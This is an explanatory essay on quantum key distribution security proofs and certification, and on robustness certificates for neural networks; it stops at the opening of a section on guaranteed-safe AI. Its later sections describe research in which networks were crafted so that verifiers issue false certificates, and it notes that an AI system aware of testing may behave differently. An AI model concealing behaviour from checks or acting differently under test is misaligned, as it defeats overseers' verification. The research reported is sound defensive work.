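*Towards Global Quantum Key Distribution* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that QKD with trusted or partly trusted devices has reached 110 million bits per second and, in a field test of a different system, covered more than 500 kilometres without trusted relays. The device-independent link of Lu and colleagues averaged 0.06 bits per second over 11 kilometres, nearly two billion times slower than the fastest system. At that rate, generating a 256-bit key for an ordinary cipher takes over an hour, and generating enough key to encrypt a one-megabyte photograph with a one-time pad takes about four years. The hour is only an average, because Alice and Bob would have to complete the 26-day run before extracting any key.

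Lu and colleagues think that feasible improvements could raise the rate of entanglement over ten kilometres from about one pair every two seconds to more than 10,000 pairs per second. At the present yield of secret bits per pair, that would give roughly a thousand secret bits per second, enough to replace the keys of ordinary ciphers frequently but not to encrypt much data with one-time pads.

For now, measurement-device-independent QKD is the better choice for most users. It doesn't require them to trust the detectors, and it still works over hundreds of kilometres with ordinary lasers, but they must keep checking and protecting their transmitters. With device-independent QKD, they would not have to describe the light sources either, but they would still have to seal their laboratories and, if they suspect the manufacturer, decide what to do with used devices.

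## Are the proofs complete, and who checks the equipment?

Somebody has to verify that a QKD proof is correct and that the equipment matches the proof's device model. Neither task is finished, even for BB84 with weak laser pulses and decoy states, the version most practical systems use, but both have advanced since 2025.

### Gaps between published theorems

In *QKD security proofs for decoy-state BB84* (2025), Tupkary, Tan and colleagues looked for gaps in the published proofs for this version. A revised version of their review appeared in *Reviews of Modern Physics* in September 2026. Broadly, the review requires a complete proof to specify every step of the protocol, model both laser pulses and detectors that cannot count photons, allow for a finite number of signals and cover every attack that quantum theory permits. No single publication met all the criteria.

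Theorists had often proved one part themselves and taken the rest from earlier papers with different assumptions. The timing of public announcements shows how this can go wrong. A proof usually treats the bits that Alice and Bob compare as a random sample, so Eve must not be able to predict which signals will end up in it. She can't if Alice and Bob announce their bases after the last signal has arrived. But if they announce bases while signals are still on their way, and stop once they have enough bits of each kind, Eve can keep a tally and guess which kind they still need. Deng, Ji and colleagues (2026) note in *FVQKD* that such early announcements invalidate the sampling step.

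The review also found problems with the rule for accepting a run. Many proofs cover a protocol in which Alice and Bob decide beforehand which results they will accept and how long the key will be. In practice they prefer to measure the error rate first and then extract as much key as it allows, which is a different protocol. Suppose a theorem guarantees an ε of 10⁻¹⁰ for each possible key length, and the measurements could lead to any of 100,000 lengths. Adding up the bounds gives a weaker guarantee for the whole procedure, an ε of 10⁻⁵. A proof designed for variable lengths can guarantee a much smaller ε, but it has to be worked out separately.

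According to the review, later papers inherited flaws from a decoy-state proof that Charles Lim and others published in 2014. In *A consolidated and accessible security proof for finite-size decoy-state quantum key distribution*, Wiesemann and colleagues (2024) set out to replace these piecemeal arguments with one readable proof. They noticed that in the variant with a single decoy brightness, Alice and Bob perform the acceptance test after error correction, a difference that earlier proofs had not addressed.

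A proof can also go wrong by relying on a symmetry that the protocol lacks. Many proofs first assume that Eve attacks every signal in the same way. If the protocol treats all signals alike, shuffling them makes no difference, so she gains little by varying her attack, and the proof can be extended to arbitrary attacks by multiplying part of ε by a correction factor. Ben-Shahar, Morag and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum Cryptography and Autoformalization in Lean*, give two values for this factor. For a million signals, the general one is about 10⁷⁸. If the error-correction scheme shares a further symmetry of BB84, a factor of about 10¹⁷ is enough. Anyone who used the smaller factor for a scheme without that symmetry would understate the bound on failure by about 60 powers of ten. Alice and Bob can compensate for either factor by aiming for a much smaller initial ε, but they have to know which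 factor applies.

Ben-Shahar and colleagues also recount that Belzig found a gap in the standard form of this argument, and that Nahar and others closed it by proving a weaker bound than theorists had claimed. That seems typical of the known gaps. They have not given Eve a way to steal keys, but they mean that the ε on a data sheet may have no valid proof.

A decade earlier, the critic Horace Yuen had made a similar complaint in *Security of Quantum Key Distribution* (2016). He argued that the proofs were incomplete, especially in their treatment of error correction, and that the burden of proof lay with those who claimed security. His objections to the definition of ε have persuaded few specialists, but their own review partly supports his claim that the proofs were incomplete.

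### Two fuller proofs

*Protocol-level description and self-contained security proof of decoy-state BB84 QKD protocol* (Mizutani, Sasaki and Kato, 2025) presents a proof of nearly 70 pages, written with certification in mind. It describes the protocol in flowcharts, which specify details such as Bob announcing his results after each block of pulses, and translates every operation into mathematics. The resulting key rate closely agrees with earlier ones. The paper's contribution is an unbroken derivation from the protocol to ε.

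They also list their nine assumptions in a table, which makes them easy to compare with the attacks. One is that all of Bob's detectors perform identically, which was false of the system in the time-shift attack. Another describes a detector by just two fixed numbers, its efficiency and its dark count rate. The proof allows Eve to send any light into the receiver, including bright light, but a blinded detector no longer behaves as those two numbers predict.

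Four of the review's five authors helped write the other proof. *A rigorous and complete security proof of decoy-state BB84 quantum key distribution* (Tupkary, Nahar and colleagues, 2026) combines authentication, finite runs, decoy states and realistic detectors in one modular framework, so that others can adapt it to different protocols. It outlines how to include imperfect devices but leaves most of that work for later.

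Other researchers have received the two proofs well so far. Ben-Shahar and colleagues cite both as end-to-end proofs, and Tupkary and colleagues contributed theirs to the 2026 meeting of QCrypt, the main annual conference on quantum cryptography. The revised review more cautiously describes the new proofs as still under scrutiny, which is sensible given how long earlier flaws went unnoticed.

### Proofs checked by computer

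In October 2026, two teams published computer-checked proofs that BB84 is secure. Each team believes its proof is the first to cover the whole argument for finite runs. Both used proof assistants, which are programs that accept a theorem only if every step of its proof follows from stated definitions and axioms. A small core program called the kernel checks each step, so readers need not trust the people or AI systems that wrote the proof.

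Deng and colleagues used the proof assistant Rocq to formalize a well-known 2012 proof by Marco Tomamichel and others. The project runs to about 150,000 lines. The team found that the published argument had skipped a case. The proof considers only the runs that pass the error test, and to do so it divides a small parameter by the square root of the probability of passing. The next step uses a theorem that requires the result to be less than 1. But Eve can disturb the line so badly that a run almost never passes. If the parameter is 10⁻⁵ and the probability of passing is 10⁻¹², the result is 10, and the theorem does not apply.

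The protocol is still secure in this case, because Alice and Bob hardly ever accept any key. Deng and colleagues added the missing case. Tomamichel then told them that he and Anthony Leverrier had already covered it in a later paper.

They also worked out an example with 10,000 bits for the key and another 10,000 for the error test. If the test shows at most 1% errors, Alice and Bob can extract 2,000 bits with an ε of about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. The formula for very long runs, 1 − 2h(e), would give about 8,400. Most of the difference comes from the small sample. For an ε that small, Alice and Bob have to allow for an error rate of nearly 8% in the bits they did not compare. The 2,000 bits also leave some margin, since the team proved that at least 2,625 would be safe.

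Ben-Shahar and colleagues used a different proof assistant, Lean, and had AI agents based on Claude and GPT write most of the steps. With the same tools, they found a tighter bound on one quantity in the proof, which lengthens the key slightly. They also caught a mistake in an early version, where an AI-generated protocol computed the key from Alice's and Bob's strings combined, although neither of them had both. Lean's kernel could not detect this, because a theorem about an impossible protocol can still be true. The team then created a language for protocols in which each action can use only what one party has, plus public messages. People still have to check that the definitions describe the intended protocol.

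A computer-checked proof makes an error in the reasoning very unlikely, but it does not narrow the gap between the device model and the device. Both teams modelled qubits and left out weak laser pulses and decoy states. Deng and colleagues assume, among other conditions, that there are no side channels, and they give detector blinding as an example of what this excludes. Such a proof would therefore not have made a buyer of Clavis2 any safer.

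### Requirements for the equipment

Someone has to measure a product to compare it with its device model. Many governments evaluate security products under Common Criteria, an international scheme in which the maker states what a product protects against, an independent laboratory tests it and a national authority certifies the result. The standard ISO/IEC 23837, published in 2023, adapts the scheme to QKD. Its first part sets out requirements, and the second, ISO/IEC (2023), covers evaluation and testing methods. Länger and Fröwis (2022) of ID Quantique described the second part as an entire catalogue of tests.

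The scheme also uses protection profiles, which list the requirements for one type of product. According to StandICT.eu's *QKD Security Certification*, the European standards body ETSI approved a profile in 2022 for systems in which Alice prepares signals and Bob measures them. BSI's *Common Criteria Protection Profile* (2024) records that a revised version later received a certificate. This version requires the most thorough of the scheme's five levels of vulnerability analysis. The certificate confirms that the requirements are properly written, but it does not make any product secure.

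Testing by an independent laboratory matters because makers may miss the same flaws as their theorists, as ID Quantique did with its patch for Clavis2. But few laboratories have the equipment and experience to do this testing. In September 2025, the German testing company TÜVIT was still setting up what TÜV NORD's *The key to quantum security* (2025) called Europe's first laboratory for testing QKD systems.

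### The ELVIS evaluation

Less than a year later, TÜVIT had finished evaluating ELVIS, a QKD system that distributes entangled photons, made by the German company Quantum Optics Jena. In a press release reprinted in The Quantum Insider's *Quantum Optics Jena’s ELVIS System Passes Independent Security Testing for Quantum Communication* (2026), the company said ELVIS had undergone six tests over three months under ISO/IEC 23837, with "no major weaknesses found or exploited." It also called ELVIS the first quantum communication system to resist real-world hacking techniques.

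Quantum Computing Report (2026) adds that TÜVIT looked for side channels in the hardware, using a method from QuNET+BlueCert, a German federal research project on certification. The account does not name the six attacks, and TÜVIT does not appear to have published its own report.

The result gives some assurance. Outsiders spent three months attacking the product, which is far more testing than the first buyers of QKD equipment could count on, and they would have had a fair chance of finding a flaw as glaring as the one in Clavis2. But BSI's survey lists 49 attack paths. Six tests probably leave many of those untried, even if one test covers several and some don't apply to entangled photons, and there may also be attacks that nobody has thought of.

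The word "major" is also vague. Even a small leak, such as the one Lamas-Linares and Kurtsiefer measured, would invalidate ε if the formula for the key length ignored it. A list of measured values with their uncertainties would be more useful for the security proof than a verdict. The verdict also does not automatically apply to the next unit off the production line, or to the same unit after Eve has sent light into it.

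Evaluating a system is also different from certifying it. The company says the tests support efforts to develop certification standards. The profile that BSI certified would not fit ELVIS anyway, because it covers systems in which Alice prepares the signals without entanglement.

### Searching for unknown flaws

A laboratory that works from a catalogue tests for known flaws. Alfassi and colleagues propose fuzzing to find new ones. The tester treats the receiver as a black box, sends it unusual light and observes its output.

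Alfassi and colleagues distinguish two flaws in a receiver. It may respond to light outside the set of signals in the protocol, and it may also interpret that light as a valid bit. A receiver that detects a photon arriving late has the first flaw. If it records the late photon as an ordinary 0 or 1, it also has the second, which is usually what makes an attack possible. For each of Bob's possible measurement results, they calculate backwards through his optics to find every state of light that could have caused it. The set of these states can be much larger than the set of signals Alice sends, and Eve can choose any state in it.

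Detector blinding exploits both flaws. The claim that fuzzing would have revealed it seems plausible, because a flash just after the gate makes an unblinded detector click. A tester who varied only brightness and timing would have seen something odd without knowing what an avalanche photodiode is.

Still, Alfassi and colleagues made the argument about fifteen years after the attack became known, when it was clear which properties of light to vary. A tester without that knowledge would also have to consider wavelength, pulse length, polarization and combinations of pulses, and could not try them all. Fuzzing is also better at finding flaws in receivers than at finding leaks. It would not reveal that a circuit board emits radio signals, because the receiver's output would look normal. A better test of the method would be whether it finds an unknown flaw in a current product.

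### What the security agencies advise

The national agencies that advise governments on encryption are mostly unconvinced by QKD. The French, German, Dutch and Swedish agencies issued a joint position paper, which Hemmert of BSI summarized in his 2024 talk. They accept that QKD can in theory be secure against unlimited computing power, but they consider it impractical for the vast majority of uses and its security not yet mature enough. They prioritize post-quantum cryptography or keys shared in advance.

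Hemmert gave three of their reasons for calling QKD immature: no standards body had standardized a QKD protocol, no comprehensive proofs covered realistic conditions, and methods for evaluating resistance to attacks were missing. He stressed standardization because a small change can make a secure scheme insecure, and even experienced cryptographers make such mistakes. The gaps that Tupkary and colleagues found support him. Proofs from 2025 and 2026 have since answered part of the second objection, and the ELVIS tests show that a laboratory can at least apply an evaluation method. Neither settles how to prove security for imperfect equipment. Wiesemann and colleagues say that a proof covering most known attacks is still an open task.

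*Quantum-based key distribution (QKD)*, a summary by the German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC, adds the agencies' practical objections. QKD needs expensive special hardware and works only over limited distances. It also needs authentication, so it can't replace other cryptography entirely. The institute points out that if Alice and Bob authenticate their messages with post-quantum signatures, that part of the system is only as secure as the signatures.

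This last objection is weaker than it sounds, because Mizutani and colleagues require only that nobody can break the authentication while the protocol is running. An opponent who learns to forge the signatures twenty years later cannot impersonate Alice in the earlier run, so the old keys stay secret.

The British and American agencies have been at least as sceptical. In 2020, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre declined to endorse QKD for government or military use. The US National Security Agency does not support using it in national security systems unless someone overcomes its limitations, including the difficulty of validating the hardware.

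In 2023, the QKD theorists Renato Renner and Ramona Wolf published a rebuttal of the American objections, arguing that some were unjustified and that researchers could be expected to resolve the others in the foreseeable future. Wolf was also one of four researchers who commented in October 2026, when Germany was about to connect test networks in Bavaria, Berlin and Thuringia. In *Sicherere Kommunikation durch Quantentechnologie*, Becher, Tittel and colleagues (2026) see QKD as a possible building block for secure communication that has not yet caught up with more practical alternatives. That is not far from the agencies' position. The two sides disagree more about whether the equipment will improve enough to be worth the cost than about its present state.

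### A sign of weakness or of maturity?

Researchers were already arguing about what the attacks meant before the blinding results appeared. In 2009, Valerio Scarani and Christian Kurtsiefer wrote "The black paper of quantum cryptography", which objected to the common claim that the laws of physics alone make QKD secure, since users also have to trust their devices. They thought every known threat could be dealt with in principle, but expected the field to split. People who built practical systems might have to moderate their security claims, and people who wanted the strongest security might have to stop claiming their systems were useful.

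Lydersen and colleagues, who published the attack on Clavis2 and QPN 5505 in 2010, were more optimistic. They saw such attacks as a sign that QKD had matured, because people only bother to break technology that has moved beyond theory, and attacks had also made ordinary cryptography stronger.

The comparison with ordinary cryptography is only partly fair. When cryptanalysts fail to break a published cipher, everyone who uses it gains confidence in it, but a laboratory's failure to break a QKD receiver is evidence only about that model, and perhaps only about that unit. Attacks make QKD more secure only if manufacturers change their products and outsiders then attack the new versions, as the Waterloo group did with Clavis2. Such tests of commercial products are still rare.

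Scarani and Kurtsiefer's forecast has held up well. Device-independent QKD requires the least trust in the equipment but is still too slow for most uses, while the security of the fast systems depends on whether someone has measured the hardware correctly.

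## What do certificates for neural networks guarantee, and how have they failed?

Researchers also prove theorems about AI, mostly about single neural networks. A neural network computes its output through layers of simple units called neurons. The computation uses up to billions of numbers, called parameters, which are adjusted during training. An engineer can't read the parameters and predict how the network will treat a new input.

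An attacker can make a neural network give an image a different label by changing the image so slightly that people see no difference. A program called a verifier tries to prove that no such change exists for a given image. If it succeeds, the user has a certificate, a checkable statement that the network has a given property for a given set of inputs.

### The robustness property

A network is robust at an input x, for a distance ε, if it gives every input within ε of x the same label as x. In QKD, ε stands for a failure probability instead. Researchers usually measure the distance between inputs in one of two ways. The maximum distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. The Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it also depends on how many values change.

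Testing cannot establish robustness, because there are too many inputs to check. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If an attacker can raise or lower each value by up to two of its 255 brightness steps, there are 5³⁰⁷² possible versions of the image, a number with more than 2,000 digits.

A verifier returns "true", "false" or "unknown" for a property. It is sound if every property for which it returns "true" is true, and complete if it returns "true" for every true property. A verifier that always returns "unknown" is sound but useless, like a QKD protocol that always aborts.

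### Bound propagation

Interval bound propagation is the simplest sound method. It starts with the range of each input and calculates, layer by layer, a range certain to contain each neuron's value.

Take a network with two inputs, two neurons in the middle and one output:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ − h₂

The network labels an input "cat" if y is positive and "dog" otherwise. For the input x₁ = 0.6, x₂ = 0.4, the neurons give 1.0 and 0.2, so y is 0.8 and the label is "cat". The table shows the ranges of these values when an attacker can change each input by up to ε.

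| Quantity | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.35 to 0.85 |
| x₂ | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.15 to 0.65 |
| h₁ | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| h₂ | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.7 |
| y | 0.4 to 1.2 | −0.2 to 1.5 |

For ε = 0.1, y is at least 0.4, so the label is always "cat" and the verifier can issue a certificate. For ε = 0.25, the computed lower bound on y is −0.2, so the verifier has to return "unknown", although y never falls below 0.3. The bound is too low because it combines the smallest h₁, which requires x₁ to be 0.35, with the largest h₂, which requires x₁ to be 0.85.

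The verifier can often fix this by splitting the problem into pieces, a strategy called branch and bound. If x₁ is between 0.35 and 0.6, h₁ is at least 0.5 and h₂ at most 0.45, so y is at least 0.05. If x₁ is between 0.6 and 0.85, h₁ is at least 0.75 and h₂ at most 0.7, so y is again at least 0.05. The two pieces cover every case, which proves robustness for ε = 0.25. The best current verifiers combine branch and bound with tighter bounds that account for how each neuron depends on the inputs. The number of pieces can still grow exponentially with the number of neurons, and nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

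### Certificates from random noise

Randomized smoothing avoids this problem because it only requires running the network, not analysing its neurons. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved its best-known guarantee in 2019. The user adds random noise to the image many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and takes the most common label. The guarantee covers that label, not the network's answer from a single run.

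Suppose the noise added to each pixel value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and pB the probability of the runner-up. The majority label then stays the same for every image within a Euclidean distance of

R = (σ/2) × (z(pA) − z(pB))

where z is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For example, z(0.9) is about 1.28, because a normally distributed quantity has a 90% chance of being less than 1.28 standard deviations above its mean. If σ is 0.5, pA is 0.9 and pB is 0.1, then R is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

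The formula works because moving the image by a distance d shifts the noisy copies only slightly relative to their spread. For any network, this shift can lower z(pA) by at most d/σ and raise z(pB) by at most the same amount. If the attacker moves the image by 0.3, z(pA) falls from 1.28 to no less than 0.68, so the top label still has a probability of at least 75%. At a distance of 0.64, the guarantee ends because both labels could have a probability of 50%.

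The user has to estimate the two probabilities by sampling, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. Running the network more times reduces this chance.

A radius of 0.64 also covers only tiny changes when they are spread across a whole photograph. On a scale where each pixel value runs from 0 to 1, an attacker can change one value by 0.64. But a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and an attacker who changes all of them equally can change each by only 0.0016, less than half a brightness step. Cohen and his coauthors certified the correct label for 49% of test photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, at a radius of 0.5.

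### What verifiers can prove today

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, compares verifiers on standard problems. Eight teams took part in the previous round (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The latest round had thirteen tools and 3,618 problems (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of the problems in the main track, either by proving the property or by finding a counterexample.

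The largest network in the competition, an image classifier, had 138 million parameters. The largest language models have thousands of times as many. The winner proved all 18 properties of the classifier, some of which covered only attacks that change a single pixel.

Besides being large, language models use a design called the transformer, whose calculations are harder to bound. The competition included two small transformers for images, with at most 76,000 parameters. The winner proved robustness for only 61.5% of 200 images, even though an attacker could change each pixel value by just one brightness step. Another tool, ACT, reported success on all 200. That result deserves little weight, because the test's designers had removed nearly all images with known counterexamples, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed. ACT also lost points for ten wrong answers on other problems.

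Developers can train networks to be easier to certify, but this makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues list six state-of-the-art networks trained this way. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, the best one labels 83.5% of unaltered test images correctly. It labels 66.0% both correctly and with a certificate for changes of up to two brightness steps. A similar network labels 57.2% of unaltered images correctly, and 35.5% both correctly and with a certificate for changes of up to eight steps.

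Many of the competition's properties don't involve images. In some problems, a network advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, and the verifier has to prove that the network never gives certain advice in certain situations. Others concern limits on power lines or the stability of a controller for a small drone. One set deals with language, including whether a small network recognizes that a user is asking if a chatbot is human. The network receives 30 numbers that summarize a sentence, and the property covers every input in a box around several paraphrases. The winner proved the property for 418 of the 1,080 boxes in this set and found counterexamples for the other 662. The proof doesn't cover the language model that turns sentences into numbers, and a counterexample in the box may not correspond to any sentence a person could write.

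Some researchers have tried to certify a whole language model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests a method on GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. The method aims to certify that the model's most likely next word, or piece of a word, stays the same under small changes to its input. The calculated bounds were not reliable on their own, so the researchers multiplied them by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, the method certified 54% of 50 samples at a radius of 0.002, but some of the certificates were false. A factor of 2 lowered the rate to 40% and eliminated the false certificates that the researchers had found by sampling and searching for counterexamples. Choosing the factor this way provides evidence that the remaining certificates are correct, but does not prove it.

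None of these properties concerns an AI system's effects in the world. Verifiers also make mistakes, even on narrow properties. Eight of the thirteen tools in the 2026 competition lost points for wrong answers or missing counterexamples. One tool had 955 such errors, mostly because of a last-minute bug, and the winner had one. The runner-up, which two researchers built in two months by having the AI system Claude write the code, had none.

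These counts probably miss some errors. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but the organizers have no such test for a verifier's claim that a network is robust. They generally accept the claim unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. They hope eventually to require verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

### A valid certificate for the wrong label

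A certificate guarantees that a network gives the same label to all nearby inputs, not that the label is correct. In 2020, Amin Ghiasi, Ali Shafahi and Tom Goldstein showed how an attacker could exploit this. They changed images by much more than the certificates allowed for, but in ways that looked natural to people, such as smooth changes in colour and shading. The networks mislabelled the new images and still issued certificates for them.

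The attack did not contradict any theorem. For example, a network's certificate for an image of a cat might cover changes up to a distance of ε = 0.5. If the attacker moves the image by a distance of 10, the result is outside the certified set. It may be deep inside the region that the network labels "dog", where all its neighbours are also labelled "dog", so the new image can get a valid certificate for that label.

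This matters because someone who receives an image usually doesn't have the original to compare it with. If the attacker moved the image by less than ε, a certificate for the received image implies that the original had the same label. But no calculation on the received image can show that the attacker stayed within this limit. A user who treats the certificate as a sign that the image is genuine will therefore trust the images that Ghiasi and his coauthors made.

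### Rounding and the order of addition

Certificates can also fail inside the certified set because computers round numbers. The common 64-bit floating-point format stores about 16 significant decimal digits. It can represent 2⁵³ (about 9 quadrillion) but not 2⁵³ + 1, which the computer rounds to 2⁵³. A computer working from left to right therefore gets 0 for 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, although the exact answer is 1. It gets the correct answer if the sum is reordered as 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1.

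A neuron may add thousands of numbers, and the order of addition depends on the processor, the software and how many images the network processes at once. When a graphics processor divides the work among many units, the order can change from one run to the next. Most verifiers nevertheless prove properties of an idealized network that does exact arithmetic.

The consequences were known before 2025. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found pairs of images for which MIPVerify, a complete verifier, had certified a network as robust, but which the network labelled differently when run in ordinary software. They had adjusted the brightness of the starting images until the network was only just robust, so that a tiny rounding error was enough to change the label. They also warned of an attacker who supplies the network as well as the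 images, for instance to a company that accepts networks from outsiders if they pass a verifier. Zombori and colleagues demonstrated that danger in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), with a network whose hidden behaviour MIPVerify failed to detect because of rounding in the verifier's own calculations.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) proved in *No Soundness in the Real World* that careful rounding is not enough to make a verifier safe, even if it rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, as interval methods can, so that the range always contains the exact result. They call a verifier theoretically sound if its proofs hold for the exact mathematical network, and practically sound if they hold for the network as it runs on a particular machine.

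If a verifier calculates the sum above, 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1, with careful rounding, it gets a range from 1 to 1, which contains the exact answer. A machine that adds the same numbers in the other order gets 0, which is outside the range. The verifier's bound is correct for exact arithmetic but false for that machine.

To test real verifiers, the researchers modified a network that recognizes handwritten digits so that it would work well on some machines and badly on others. One version labelled 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic but 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic, which stores about seven digits. Another did the reverse. The accuracy of three more versions depended on the order in which numbers were added. One of these, running the same software on the same graphics processor, labelled 0.11% of images correctly when it processed them one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them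 ten at a time.

They then ran eight verifiers, some in several configurations, on the first 100 test images. A configuration passed a test only if it never certified the altered network as robust.

| What the network's behaviour depends on | Where the bad behaviour appeared | Configurations that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic | At one of the two precisions | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easiest for verifiers | In 5 of 8 computing environments | 0 of 10 |
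| Order of addition, harder | In 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest | In none of 8 | 10 of 10 |

Every verifier failed at least two of the four tests, even DeepPoly and DeepZ, whose developers had accounted for rounding. Szász and colleagues attribute the passes on the harder order test to luck, since the theory does not guarantee that these verifiers would cover the right results.

Of the four tests, the harder order test is the most convincing, since six configurations approved a network that did fail on one of the machines. The precision test is weaker evidence because the verifiers worked at one precision while the bad behaviour appeared at the other, and a careful user could have avoided that mismatch. The hardest order test is also weaker because the bad behaviour never appeared on any of the machines the researchers tried. They argue that a verifier should catch it anyway,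 because it is very hard to know every order that a complicated system might use.

### Does rounding matter for ordinary networks?

All these networks were designed to deceive. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) examines whether networks built without that intent are also at risk, by testing a certifier that Murray and two colleagues had published a year earlier. The certifier came with a computer-checked proof and calculated with exact fractions, which ruled out rounding errors in its own arithmetic.

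The certifier uses a Lipschitz constant, which bounds how quickly the network's scores can change. Suppose the top label leads the runner-up by 2 points, and this lead can change by at most 5 points per unit of Euclidean distance. Within a distance of 0.3, the lead can shrink by at most 1.5 points, so the label cannot change. This test takes milliseconds, and other researchers have applied the approach to billion-parameter networks they designed for the purpose.

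Murray found false certificates for all three of the networks he tried, but only at distances between about 4 hundred-millionths and 2 millionths. At the distances people normally use, from 0.141 to 0.3, his search found no false certificate for any ordinary test image. The search could have missed some, but the result suggests that rounding is a minor problem for an honestly trained network using 32-bit arithmetic.

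He then altered the networks' parameters to make the rounding errors about a million times larger. The altered digit network was almost as accurate as before, at 98.33% instead of 98.40%, and the certifier still issued certificates for 9,549 of 10,000 test images. At least 24 of those certificates were false. For an altered network trained on CIFAR-10, at least 370 were false, or 7.9% of those issued. The certifier could not distinguish the altered networks from the originals because its exact arithmetic leaves out the rounding errors that occur when a network runs.

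So the danger from rounding depends mainly on where the network comes from. It is small for a company that trains its own network, but a company that downloads one from a stranger cannot rely on a certificate that doesn't account for rounding.

### Possible repairs

With fixed-point arithmetic, the order of addition does not affect the result, because every number is stored as a whole number of small units. This holds as long as the total does not become too large to store. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a route to practical soundness, and Jia and Rinard recommended networks with such simplified numbers for the same reason. A developer has to convert the network first, and the certificate then applies to the converted version.

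Another option is to make the machine deterministic, so that it always adds in the same order. Szász and colleagues proved that interval bounds are practically sound if the verifier follows that order and uses the same precision and rounding rules. But the certificate then holds for only one configuration, and even processing ten images at a time instead of one could invalidate it.

Murray solves this by calculating how much rounding can change the scores and requiring a larger lead. In the example above, if rounding could reduce the top label's lead by 0.1 points, the lead would have to exceed 1.6 instead of 1.5. His new certifier rejected every known false certificate, and he checked the theory behind it with the proof assistant Rocq. The table shows the share of test images it certified in 32-bit arithmetic. For the last column, the certifier also used more precise measurements of the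 network, made before deployment.

| Test images | Ignoring rounding | Allowing for rounding | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
| Letters and digits (EMNIST-Balanced) | 77.8% | 74.1% | 76.2% |
| Small colour images (CIFAR-10) | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |

The penalty is small except on CIFAR-10. ERAN, an older set of tools that includes DeepPoly, also has a mode that accounts for 32-bit rounding. Murray found that it certified the correct label for about 90% of the digits but for at most 0.02% of the images in four other sets, even though it had to rule out a smaller set of changes. A sound verifier is not much use if it certifies almost nothing, so keeping the penalty small is progress.

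His certifier has limits too. It covers only simple networks without the special layers of a transformer, and it assumes that the machine rounds each operation separately in the standard way. Many AI chips combine operations or use their own routines, which the theory does not yet cover. The certifier certified nothing in 16-bit arithmetic, and AI chips often use 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers to save time and memory. Nobody has formally verified its roughly 2,000 lines of Python, so a programming error could invalidate its certificates even though the theorems are correct.

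The most direct approach is to verify the program that actually runs. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro et al., 2025) argues that verification has to close the "implementation gap" between the mathematical network and its software. General software verifiers already model rounding, memory and other details. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias et al., 2025) tested eight of them on 912 pieces of neural network code with known answers.

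One piece of code calculates x / (|x| + 1), which some networks use inside their neurons. In exact arithmetic, the result never falls as x rises. In 32-bit arithmetic, raising x from 15 by about 0.000003 lowers the result from 0.9375 to about 0.9374999. The tools are supposed to find such cases. On average, they gave a correct verdict on 11% of the problems and a wrong one on 3%, so about one in five of their verdicts was wrong. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time, and the largest network in the test had only 170,000 parameters.

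Manino and colleagues conclude that these tools are not ready for neural networks, but report that most of them improved greatly between 2023 and 2024, after the release of an earlier version of the test. The new version is part of the main annual competition for software verifiers starting in 2026.

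## What would a guarantee about a whole AI system rest on?

A certificate for a neural network covers the network's output, but not what happens when a machine or a person acts on that output. A guarantee that an AI system does no harm also requires a description of the world it acts in. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, sets out a framework for such guarantees.

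### World model, specification and verifier

The framework has three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. A verifier tries to prove that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification. It may produce a proof that the system always does so, or an upper limit on the probability that it does not. If neither is possible, Dalrymple and colleagues accept an estimate of that limit, provided it becomes more accurate as the verifier does more computing.

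Under their definition, the guarantee holds "with respect to the world model", much as a QKD proof holds for a device model. The definition adds two conditions. The specification should reflect the level of risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model should include every future effect of the system that matters to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution.

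No verifier can check that second condition, because doing so requires comparing the model with the world, and the verifier has only the model. Engineers can reduce the problem by using many world models at once. If they don't know how slippery a floor will be, they can require the system to be safe for a range of values, or give each value a probability. This works for quantities they know to be uncertain, but not for effects that nobody thought to include.

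Dalrymple and colleagues want such guarantees because they consider testing too weak. Testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day. Test results also apply only while conditions stay similar, and an AI system that can tell it is being tested may behave differently elsewhere. Dalrymple and colleagues make a comparison with bridges, about a quarter of which collapsed within the decade when built in the 1870s. A better theory of structures later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. This is a fair argument for theory, but bridge builders also measure the strength of their steel and add generous safety margins.

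### A cart with a backup brake

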